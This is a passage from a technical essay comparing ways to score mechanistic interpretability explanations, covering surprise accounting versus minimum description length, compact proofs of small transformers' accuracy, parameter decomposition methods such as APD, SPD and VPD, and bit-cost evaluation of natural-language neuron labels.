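Hilton's example uses a single reference class, but he said that explanations should be able to use other classes or combine several. He also considered "subjective" classes that don't correspond to any precise set of probabilities. He admitted that this left much of the accounting ambiguous or informal.

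Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes its traditional form as an obstacle to estimating a single individual probability, and distinguishes it from a problem that can arise when statistical methods make predictions about many individuals at once. ARC has the traditional problem because it has only one circuit, which belongs to many classes. Counting how often the circuit's gates are ORs doesn't determine which class to use.

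### What MDL would do with the same circuit

Surprise accounting closely resembles MDL. In reply to a reader, Hilton said that they share a basic idea, but that MDL is a way to choose a model for a data set, while surprise accounting is a way to evaluate an explanation of an already chosen model.

In the example, the data set would presumably be the 256 combinations of inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. Under MDL, we would replace the 15-gate circuit with a much simpler one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the circuit had to consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, "x OR NOT x" would be enough. This is an excellent summary of the data, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does.

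The prequential code from the earlier example, which estimates the chance of a yes from the answers so far, would encode 256 TRUEs in a row in about 4.8 bits. The 23-bit explanation is about 18 bits longer. If the aim is to describe the outputs, 4.8 bits is the fairer baseline, and looking inside the circuit is unnecessary. ARC's baseline of 256 bits makes sense only if merely observing that the output is always TRUE doesn't count as explaining it.

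The two methods also treat computation differently. The length of a two-part code doesn't include the receiver's computation. A sender could transmit the whole circuit in 45 bits, one for each of the 15 gates and 30 wires, and the receiver could then run it on all 256 inputs. Nothing more would need to be sent, and this code would beat every row of the earlier table except the last, even though the sender wouldn't need to understand anything about the circuit.

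Surprise accounting has to count the surprise in a computation's results in some form. Otherwise, anyone could explain any network by handing over its weights and telling the receiver to run them. In ARC's scheme, each of the 256 computations would turn out TRUE for no apparent reason and add one bit of surprise. This rule is sensible, but it makes the total harder to define than a code length, because the scorer has to decide which results are surprising and which follow from facts already stated. ARC has no general procedure for deciding this.

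### The promised paper on reference classes

When Hilton conceded that the choice of reference class was arbitrary, he said ARC was preparing a paper on this and related topics, though the core issue remained unresolved. None of the papers ARC announced over the following months is mainly about reference classes. The closest is the October 2024 paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, but it may not be the one he meant, because ARC said most of the work in it dated from 2023.

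Christiano and colleagues wanted a formal test of whether a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that turns arguments into estimates, behaves reasonably. One option was to require its errors to average zero over some distribution of mathematical expressions. This distribution plays the same role as a reference class. They called the choice of distribution "seemingly arbitrary" and thought this was perhaps the greatest limitation of the approach.

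Christiano and colleagues give an example of an estimate that is correct on average over a class but wrong for some of its members. They combined three simple estimates of the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of the matrix's entries that is hard to compute exactly. The combined estimate was correct on average over matrices with random positive and negative entries, but it was negative for some matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents cannot be negative. They found a more natural way to combine the three estimates that avoided this, but it was no longer correct on average.

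They concluded that averaging over a distribution was not an adequate test. They said their ultimate goal was a "distribution-free" test, but they had no satisfactory candidate.

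## Trading the length of a proof against the tightness of its bound

A proof needs no reference class, because it doesn't assign probabilities to the facts it uses. We can instead grade it by its length and the strength of the claim it establishes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for proofs of lower bounds on a small network's accuracy. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove more about it in fewer steps.

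### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each network in the main experiment receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models, with only one layer and one *attention head*. The head gives each input number a weight and adds up their weighted contributions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

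At one extreme, a proof can consist of running the network on every input and counting the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, a proof can establish only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work but is uninformative. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, including the exhaustive check, and ran them on all 151 networks.

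Each proof combines a general argument, valid for any network of this shape, with a calculation on one network's weights. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation.

The networks use their attention head to find the largest number. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so 42 gets roughly 140 times as much weight as 38. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number past the attention head.

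### From 16.8 million cases to 180,000

The *cubic proof* uses only part of this account. Suppose the input is 17, 5, 42, 30. The network is right if 42 gets a higher score than every other answer. For each wrong answer, we can write its score minus 42's score as a sum with one term for each number in the input. The network is right if all these sums are negative.

If we ignore the order of the numbers, the sum for this input is halfway between the sums for 17, 17, 42, 30 and 5, 5, 42, 30. If the network gets both right, both sums are negative, so the sum for the original input is negative too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It handles order by assuming the least favourable arrangement. By my count, this leaves about 180,000 cases.

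The calculation also takes fewer operations per case. Gross and colleagues split the network into five tables, which cover attention, copying, the effects of position on each, and the direct path. They compute the tables once and reuse them. The calculation takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive check, and proves that average accuracy is at least 95.3%. This bound is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong if the network might fail on any of the simpler inputs standing in for it.

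The number of cases still grows with the cube of the vocabulary (here, the 64 possible numbers). The *sub-cubic* proofs avoid this by relying on the mechanism. A number well below the largest gets so little attention that it hardly matters which number it is. The proof can therefore assume the most harmful contribution from any number at least g below the largest, instead of checking each one separately. It counts the input as wrong if another number is less than g below the largest but not equal to it. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, g was usually between 1 and 5, and this rule counted about 6.9% of inputs as wrong.

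Finding the best values of g by the obvious method takes longer than checking every input. But the search doesn't add to the proof's length, because the proof only has to list the values and verify that they work.

Another trick reduces how much the bound loosens when the proof takes the worst case of each part of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes 10 whenever another contributes −10, and both contribute 0 otherwise. Their sum is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof's bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

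The remaining strategies simplify the tables. The attention table consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number being attended to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof can use it in place of the full table, as long as it allows for the error this introduces.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proven | Unexplained dimensions |
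|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
| The same, with cheaper error bounds | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

The proofs in the last three rows save little or no computation on networks this small. Their advantage is that the computation needed to handle attention and the direct path would grow more slowly with network size, but here their bounds are much weaker.

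The cubic proof needs far less computation than checking every input when the inputs are longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### How much of the network the proof explains

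The last column of the table gives Gross and colleagues' measure of understanding, the *unexplained dimensionality* of a proof. This is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the structure the proof relies on is correct. The exhaustive check assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores to fill in for each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof leaves only the 12,800 entries of its five tables, which fits the reported figure of 2^14.

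Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that compact proofs depend on understanding. But unexplained dimensionality is a rough measure. It measures how much a proof treats as a black box, and it is not a description length. The network has only 8,320 weights, fewer than the cubic proof's 12,800 table entries, because the tables are products of smaller matrices. Listing the weights would therefore describe the network with fewer numbers, without explaining anything.

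Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. Across the 151 networks, proofs that used the single-pattern approximation of attention tended to give tighter bounds when the approximation was better. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the approximation accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound, and an improvement of one standard deviation went with a bound tighter by about 2.6 percentage points.

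*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a network's mechanism. It credits Gross and colleagues with showing that faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. But the evidence links faithfulness to tighter bounds only among proofs of the same kind. Across all the strategies, the proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter account of a network usually loses something. A loose bound alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is bad.

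### Small errors without a pattern

Most of the looseness in the shortest proofs' bounds comes from what Gross and colleagues call *structureless* errors, which look like noise and remain after the proof has used every known pattern.

Suppose a simplified calculation puts a network's score for the right answer 3 above its score for a wrong one. The calculation leaves out 100 small terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1. In the worst case they add up to −10, so a proof that uses only their size can't guarantee that the network is right. But if the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1 and reaches −3 only about 0.2% of the time.

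The gap between worst-case and typical error widens when errors pass through several steps. When two matrices of width 32 are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of 32 products. If the original entries are equal in size and random in sign, the worst-case sum is √32, or about 5.7, times the typical size. The attention table is a product of four matrices, which takes three multiplications, so the ratio can grow to about 180.

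Gross and colleagues tested this on one network. After removing the main patterns from the four matrices, they measured how much the leftover part of the attention table could favour one number over another. They compared the true value with several bounds that hold whatever the signs of the errors. In these units, attention rises by about 7 for each step from one number to the next, so the last column converts each figure into steps.

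| How the leftover error is measured | Size | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best bound without multiplying out all four matrices | 5.66 | 0.8 |
| Largest stretch of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest stretch of each matrix, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Cheap bound applied to one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 | 395 |

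The true error is too small to make the network confuse 42 with 41. But with a bound of 14 steps, a proof can't rule out that the network attends as much to 28 as to 42. Only about 40% of inputs have a largest number at least 14 above every smaller number in the input, so a proof that uses this bound can't cover most inputs. Switching to this bound lowered the proven accuracy of the same network from 64% to 29%. The bound of 395 steps is useless, since the numbers span only 63.

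Understanding the network better could tighten the bound if the errors have some hidden structure that keeps them small. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If they are right, the bound is loose partly because of the standard of proof rather than a gap in anyone's understanding of the network.

### Estimating the errors instead

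ARC responded by giving up on a worst-case bound. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, drafted a heuristic estimator for the same networks. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are, but its post gives no figures. The size of the improvement matters because the cubic proof already falls only 4.6 points short for inputs of four numbers.

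Unlike a valid proof, which can only understate the accuracy, the estimator can overstate it by any amount. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) acknowledges that such estimates often have no provable bound on their quality, and shows how bad they can be by estimating the number of valid sudoku grids. Counting all the ways to fill 81 cells with digits and treating the 27 rules (for nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) as independent gives about 0.00003 grids. Exactly counting the ways to fill the boxes, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21.

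The first answer is obviously wrong, because it is less than one and sudoku grids exist. The second is too low by a factor of more than 10^17, but nothing about the number or the calculation shows it. An estimator for a network could miss a correlation in the same way, so anyone relying on it would need some other reason to believe that it had found the important correlations.

The proofs themselves have a smaller gap, because they treat the network's arithmetic as exact when a computer actually rounds its results. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could bound the rounding error, but they left this for later work.

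The easiest way to estimate the accuracy of one of these networks is to test it. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would usually give the answer to within 0.03 percentage points, without the proofs or the estimator. Gross and colleagues present compact proofs mainly as a way to measure understanding, and Wu makes a similar case for his approach, because sampling can show that a network has some property without showing why.

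### Adding on a clock face

The networks that find the largest number have no *MLP*, a layer of neurons that most transformers include. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function. In the next experiment, neurons output zero whenever the sum is negative, so different neurons are active on different inputs, which makes an MLP hard to summarize.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to an MLP. The networks it studies add two numbers from 0 to 58 and output the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what the MLP in these networks computes, but only by running it on every pair of inputs.

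Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron responds to a wave of one main frequency, and that neurons sharing a frequency are spread roughly evenly around a circle. Adding up their outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would be proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is the frequency. This is greatest when c is the correct answer.

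The explanation makes a short proof possible because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, whatever the inputs. The error from each rectangle therefore depends only on its width and position. One pass over the 512 neurons gives an error bound that covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

For the four frequencies in the main network, this bound was 48% to 70% of the size of the true integral. The actual error was 3% to 5%, so the bound was at least ten times too large. The errors again partly cancel, because some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and others have too few, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to use this.

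The paper counts any bound below 100% as informative. A cruder bound that doesn't use the explanation already gives 85%, which is a fairer baseline. Of 151 networks, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched, giving 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of these, the actual errors were all below 10%, and the median bound was 40%, a little under half of the cruder one. So the explanation saves work in more than one network. But these bounds apply to the MLP's error in approximating an integral, and they don't establish the accuracy of the whole network.

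Gross and colleagues had conceded that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Yip and colleagues did learn something new about a well-studied network, although they noticed the pattern in the weights before using the bound to check it.

### Why the two scales have no common total

MDL can add the length of an explanation to the length of the data that remains to be encoded because both are measured in bits. A proof's length is measured in operations and the shortfall of its bound in percentage points, so adding them requires a conversion rate, and the choice of rate determines which proof ranks best.

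Suppose we subtract x percentage points from the accuracy a proof guarantees for each doubling of the number of operations it takes. We use the averages for four-number inputs and count the empty proof, which guarantees only 0%, as one operation. Checking every input is then best if x is below 0.2, the cubic proof is best between 0.2 and 3.8, and the empty proof is best above 3.8. The sub-cubic proof is never best. But if we subtract a fixed amount for each operation instead of each doubling, the sub-cubic proof is best when that amount is between about 0.8 and 33 points per million operations. The experiments give no reason to prefer one penalty over the other.

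Converting both scales into bits doesn't work well either. The number of operations measures computation, which a two-part code leaves out. The shortfall isn't a probability. The cubic proof establishes that the accuracy is between 95.3% and 100%, but it gives no probabilities for the values in that range, so there is no p to put into log2(1/p). Surprise accounting can use bits for both terms because a heuristic explanation supplies probabilities.

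Even without a common unit, one proof is better than another if it is shorter and its bound is at least as tight. We can also hold the length fixed and compare the bounds, as Gross and colleagues did when they tested faithfulness. When one proof is shorter and the other has the tighter bound, as with the cubic and sub-cubic proofs, the choice depends on what the proof is for.

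## Counting the parts of a network's weights used on each input

Bits can again serve as the common unit when we describe which of a network's weights are used on each input. A dictionary of features describes activations, which are the results of the computation that the weights carry out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights themselves into separate mechanisms and used the MDL principle to judge how good a split is.

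A list of what every neuron does would be accurate but very long, and many neurons take part in several unrelated computations. Braun and colleagues start from the idea that a network doesn't need all its mechanisms for any one input. Suppose a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue. When the text is about something else, we should be able to set the weights that store this fact to zero without changing the output, even if those weights are spread over several layers.

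### Three requirements and one formula

Braun and colleagues call each candidate mechanism a *component*. It assigns a value to every weight in the network, and many of these values may be zero. The components have to meet three requirements:

- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: as few components as possible are active on any one input, meaning that the network needs them to produce its output.
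- *Simplicity*: each component involves as little machinery as possible, which Braun and colleagues measure by its *rank*.

A rank-one matrix reads from a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it.

Components can add up to the original weights and still have nothing to do with how the network works. For example, someone could take unrelated expert networks, each good at one task, and add a last component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. A single expert would then be enough for each task. Braun and colleagues therefore also require that the output stay the same when we remove any combination of the inactive components, completely or partly. The expert networks fail this test because they and the last component have to cancel each other out.

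The description length for one input is the sum, over the active components, of

log2 C + α × rank bits,

where C is the number of components. The first term names the component, so minimality keeps it small. In the second, α is the number of bits used to state how much each rank-one piece affects the output, and simplicity keeps this term small. Faithfulness adds no bits, because it limits which descriptions are allowed.

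### A layer with 10,000 weights

Suppose a layer's weights form a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 100, and we write it as the sum of 128 rank-one components, four of which are active on each input. Each active component takes 7 bits to name, plus α bits for each unit of its rank. If we set α to 8, the four components take 4 × (7 + 8) = 60 bits. If two of them are always active together, we can merge them into one component of rank two, which saves the 7 bits needed for a second name.

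| Description | Names | Ranks | Bits per input | Weights, sent once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix as one component | 0 | 800 | 800 | 80,000 |
| All 128 components | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 204,800 |
| The four active components | 28 | 32 | 60 | 204,800 |
| The same, with two merged | 21 | 32 | 53 | 204,800 |

The formula leaves out the last column, which gives the size of the weights at 8 bits per number. A rank-one component of this size has 200 numbers, so 128 of them take 124,800 more bits than the original matrix. But naming the four active components saves 740 bits per input compared with treating the matrix as a single component, so the total savings exceed the extra bits after 169 inputs.

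As with the logic circuit, a receiver who only wanted the outputs could receive the whole matrix in 80,000 bits and run it. The formula rules this out by counting the rank of every active component on every input. This rank term is hard to justify as part of a message, because a receiver who knows which components are active can add them up and run the result without knowing the size of each one's effect. But without the term, the shortest description would be a single component containing the whole network, which would take zero bits. The term is probably better understood as a penalty on complicated components than as a code length.

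The value of α is therefore important. Suppose two rank-one components are active equally often. If they are merged, only one component has to be named when both are active, but a unit of rank is added when only one is. In the example, merging shortens the description if, when either component is active, the other is also active more than 70% of the time. This threshold drops to 22% with α at 1 and rises to 90% with α at 32. Braun and colleagues accept this, and describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition.

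### Training losses that stand in for bits

Training works by small adjustments, but a count of components or a rank can only change in whole-number steps. *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD), the method Braun and colleagues introduced, therefore minimizes substitutes that can change gradually.

To encourage minimality, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the largest effects and penalizes any difference between their combined output and the original network's. The experimenter chooses how many components to keep on average, so this loss measures the error at that average number instead of the number itself.

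APD's simplicity penalty adds up the strengths of a component's rank-one pieces (its singular values), each raised to a power of at most 1. Unlike rank, this sum falls when a component shrinks. For example, at a power of 0.9, a rank-one component with a strength of 4 has a penalty of 3.5. Halving the strength cuts the penalty to 1.9 but leaves the rank at one.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The experimenter sets a coefficient for each loss. Across the four toy networks that Braun and colleagues trained, the simplicity coefficient ranged from 0.7 to 20 and the minimality coefficient from 1 to 10. The weighted sum of these losses is not a number of bits, and Braun and colleagues don't give a total in bits for any of their networks.

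### Recovering known mechanisms

The smallest toy network compresses five inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Most inputs are zero at any given time, and each column of the weight matrix matters only when its input is active, so the five columns are the natural mechanisms. APD found all five directions almost exactly, but the components were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty on strength partly caused this. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, could have found at most two components.

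Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron must help compute several. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components at random, the output barely changed as long as they kept the one for the active input. However, some components also partly computed a second function. Keeping an average of 1.28 components per input spread some functions over several components, while keeping an average of 1 resulted in more components that each computed two whole functions.

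APD also found components spanning two layers when the 50 neurons were divided between them, though more of these components mixed two functions. It worked least well on a network that the researchers had wired by hand to compute four functions. Small changes in the settings changed the result a lot, and the researchers selected the successful decomposition in the paper from many runs.

### Removing components at random

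*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced much of APD's method. Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network. SPD splits each matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, which researchers can group into larger components afterwards. For each input, small trained networks predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed without changing the output. SPD then removes random amounts within those limits and checks that the output stays the same. A further loss is lower when the small networks predict that more can be removed.

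SPD no longer fixes the number of components to keep or penalizes strength. On the network with five inputs, the lengths it found were within 1% of the correct ones. It also succeeded where APD had failed, on a version of the network with an extra matrix that passes the two hidden numbers through unchanged. It found five subcomponents for the original matrix and two for the extra one. A dictionary of features could keep splitting a layer like this into narrower features, but subcomponents have to add up to the weights.

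In the network with 100 functions, APD had split both matrices, the one leading into the neurons and the one leading out, into about 100 pieces each. SPD split the first in the same way, but left the second as a single block of rank 50, active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues now believe that APD's split of the second matrix was wrong and resulted from a poor choice of how many components to keep.

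The rejected account is much shorter by the formula, though. For an input that uses one function, with α at 8, it takes about 23 bits to describe one component that has rank one in each matrix. The other account takes 421 bits, of which 13 name one subcomponent and the block, and 408 come from their combined rank of 51. The shorter account probably fails the removal test, because 100 pieces of a rank-50 matrix have to overlap. When the researchers set the penalty on active subcomponents too high, SPD also split the second matrix into about 100 pieces, and the outputs matched less well. So the bit count is useful only for comparing decompositions that have passed the removal test.

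### A language model with 67 million parameters

Researchers had already applied SPD to one layer of the small GPT-2. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes every layer of a smaller language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. This model is the largest network that any of these three papers decomposes.

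Their method, *adVersarial Parameter Decomposition* (VPD), makes the removal test harder. Besides removing random amounts, it searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It also penalizes subcomponents that are active often, which discourages combining unrelated jobs in one subcomponent. A subcomponent that is fully active on n tokens adds about n × log2(1 + n) to the penalty, so combining two that are each active on 1,000 different tokens raises it by about 2,000. The penalty doesn't measure the length of a subcomponent's name, because an efficient code gives shorter names to subcomponents that are active more often. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

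VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use and an average of 205 were active on each token. The researchers judge quality mainly by this average and the damage from the worst removals, not by a total in bits, but we can roughly estimate that total from their figures. Naming 205 of 9,972 subcomponents takes 2,723 bits, and their ranks add 1,640 with α at 8, for a total of 4,363 bits per token. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so treating them as one component would take about 147,000 bits. As with features, the order of the names doesn't matter, and leaving it out would reduce the 2,723 bits to about 1,436.

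The 205 subcomponents behind this large apparent saving don't fully reproduce the model. Using only them raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. In the removal test, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search, though they don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable.

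The subcomponents seem about as easy to interpret as the features of *transcoders*, which are dictionaries trained to imitate what a layer does. One subcomponent responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions like "and" and "but". In the main comparison, a language model tried to spot the one text in a group that didn't activate a given subcomponent or feature. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored subcomponents with very low importance. In the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. The results on one small model make that plausible, but the loss of accuracy would need to stay manageable in much larger ones.

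### Does the network have a fixed number of mechanisms?

The main objection to these counts is that they may depend on the experimenter's choices as much as on the network. Braun and colleagues found that the loss coefficients significantly affected APD's results. SPD still has several coefficients to choose, and Bushnaq and colleagues show that when the one for minimality is too low, one input activates many subcomponents that do the same job.

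They reply that this coefficient needs much less precise tuning than APD's fixed number of components. In an ideal case, with noiseless training, exact arithmetic and inactive mechanisms that have no effect at all on the output, a value barely above zero should be enough to make the right decomposition score best, because inactive mechanisms could be removed without damaging the output. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so the coefficient also sets how much damage to the output is acceptable in exchange for removing another subcomponent.

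There is better evidence that the count doesn't grow with the size of the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main experiment. Each time, 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use (by a different threshold from the one that gave 9,972), while the number of features transcoders used grew roughly in line with the size of their dictionaries. This is an advantage over dictionaries of features, but the test varied only the number of subcomponents available, so it doesn't address the objection about coefficients.

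The way the network is built also affects the score. If one network carries out a computation in a single layer and another spreads the same computation over two, the component in the second network may have a higher rank and take more bits. Braun and colleagues would have preferred a measure unaffected by such differences but had not found one.

The count's dependence on the choice of inputs is harder to avoid. If α is 8 and there are 128 components, two mechanisms that are active together 90% of the time in one collection of texts and 30% in another would count as one component in the first and two in the second. Braun and colleagues build this dependence into their definition, which requires the shortest description per input over the training data. That is reasonable for explaining what a network does on those data, but it can miss a mechanism that the data never activate. VPD puts any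 difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents in a remainder, which it always treats as inactive. A mechanism that is active only on inputs outside the data could stay in that remainder and add nothing to the count.

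## Pricing an explanation written in words, and what the price leaves out

A feature in a dictionary, or a subcomponent of a network's weights, is a list of numbers. To describe what it does, researchers give it a label in words, such as "fires on legal citations". Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly speaking, an explanation should end with a statement in ordinary language, but they stop at the features and their strengths, so their description lengths don't include any words. The same method also works for labels, because a label predicts where a feature is active, and good predictions save bits.

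### Paying for the words and the mistakes

The explanation cost of a label is the number of bits needed to send its text, encoded using the probability a language model gives each word given the words before it. The remaining cost is the number of bits needed to send the feature's on-off pattern to a receiver who has used the label to predict where the feature is active.

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000. Sending its on-off pattern without a label takes 0.0114 bits per token. With the label, half the tokens the receiver marks are active (precision 0.5), and the receiver marks 80% of the active tokens (recall 0.8). In a million tokens, the receiver marks 1,600, of which 800 are active, so the sender uses one bit per marked token to say whether it is active. The other 200 active tokens are among the remaining 998,400, and identifying them takes about 2,746 bits. The total is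 4,346 bits, or 0.0043 per token, which saves 0.0071 bits per token.

If each word takes 10 bits, a 12-word label takes 120 bits and saves that many after about 17,000 tokens, during which the feature is active about 17 times. If a 40-word label that spells out what counts as a citation raises precision to 0.6 and recall to 0.85, the bits still needed fall to 0.0035 per token. The longer label therefore saves its extra 280 bits only after about 330,000 tokens.

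| Tokens described | Total bits, no label | Total bits, 12 words | Total bits, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 114 | 163 | 435 |
| 100,000 | 1,141 | 555 | 750 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,408 | 4,466 | 3,897 |

Ten bits per word is an assumption, and probably a little high. GPT-2's loss of about 3.3 nats per token on ordinary text is 4.8 bits per token, or roughly 6 bits per word. At that rate, it would take about 10,000 tokens for the short label to save as many bits as are needed to send it. If the sender and receiver didn't share a language model, the sender might have to spell out some 70 characters at 8 bits each, which would raise the break-even point to about 79,000 tokens.

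With a large data set, the length of a label hardly affects the total number of bits. Over the 300 million tokens that Bloom used to train the GPT-2 SAEs, the 12-word label leaves 1.3 million bits to send. A label that predicted the feature perfectly could therefore run to 130,000 words before it needed more bits in total than the 12-word label. Keeping labels readable requires some other limit on length.

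The result also depends on the mix of tokens in the test. If an evaluator tested the short label on equal numbers of active tokens and randomly chosen inactive ones, the measured precision would be 99.9% instead of 50%, because the receiver wrongly marks fewer than one inactive token in 1,000. The bit count is meaningful only if active tokens are as rare in the test as in the text the label is supposed to describe.

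### Scores that ignore length

A more common way to score a label is by correlation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which GPT-4 labels a neuron in GPT-2, for example as responding to citations, and a simulation based on the label predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

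In the constructed example, the correlation is 0.63 for the short label and 0.71 for the long one, however many tokens the evaluator tests. It therefore always favours the long label, while the bit count favours that label only above 330,000 tokens. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) selects labels in a similar way, by asking a language model which one best matches the contexts where a feature is active.

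Researchers who explain neurons with logical formulas usually put a fixed limit on length. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For image models, it scores each formula by the overlap between the regions the formula picks out and the regions where the neuron is active. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such methods, notes that the experimenter sets the formula length beforehand. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), the limit is typically about three concepts, because longer formulas wouldn't help users. Without a limit, the best possible overlap would approach 100%, since adding more concepts could cover every exception.

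A penalty in bits could replace the fixed limit on formula length. If formulas draw on 1,000 concepts and three ways of joining them, each extra concept adds 11.6 bits, so going from three concepts to ten adds 81. On a large collection of images, a small improvement in the predictions would save at least that many. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* used formulas of length ten, after finding that longer ones improved the overlap very little. In a random sample of 128 neurons, the researchers judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. For a neuron of the second kind, a formula that joins unrelated concepts with OR can save many bits even though the concepts don't form a single idea.

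No published method seems to count both the bits needed to state a prose label and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) counts both for logical rules learned from examples, and its formula would probably work for neuron labels with little change. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses MDL to test how well explanations help to predict what a model does, but its explanations are highlighted parts of the input, not sentences.

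### Text as a code for activations

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is the closest thing to a sender and receiver who communicate in prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the method. An NLA consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the resulting NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The text must stay under 500 tokens, but there is no penalty for each word.

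Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, and their results let us roughly estimate how many bits such texts use and save. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, the NLA explained about 75% of the variance with test explanations of at most 150 tokens, or 750 bits at 5 bits per token. If all directions vary equally, explaining that much variance saves one bit per activation, or 3,584 bits, far more than the text uses. But if a tenth of the directions carry nine tenths of the variance, an ideal code for normally distributed activations could match this accuracy with about 460 bits, so the text would use more bits than it saves. Neither comparison counts the bits needed to describe the reconstructor, which is itself a large language model.

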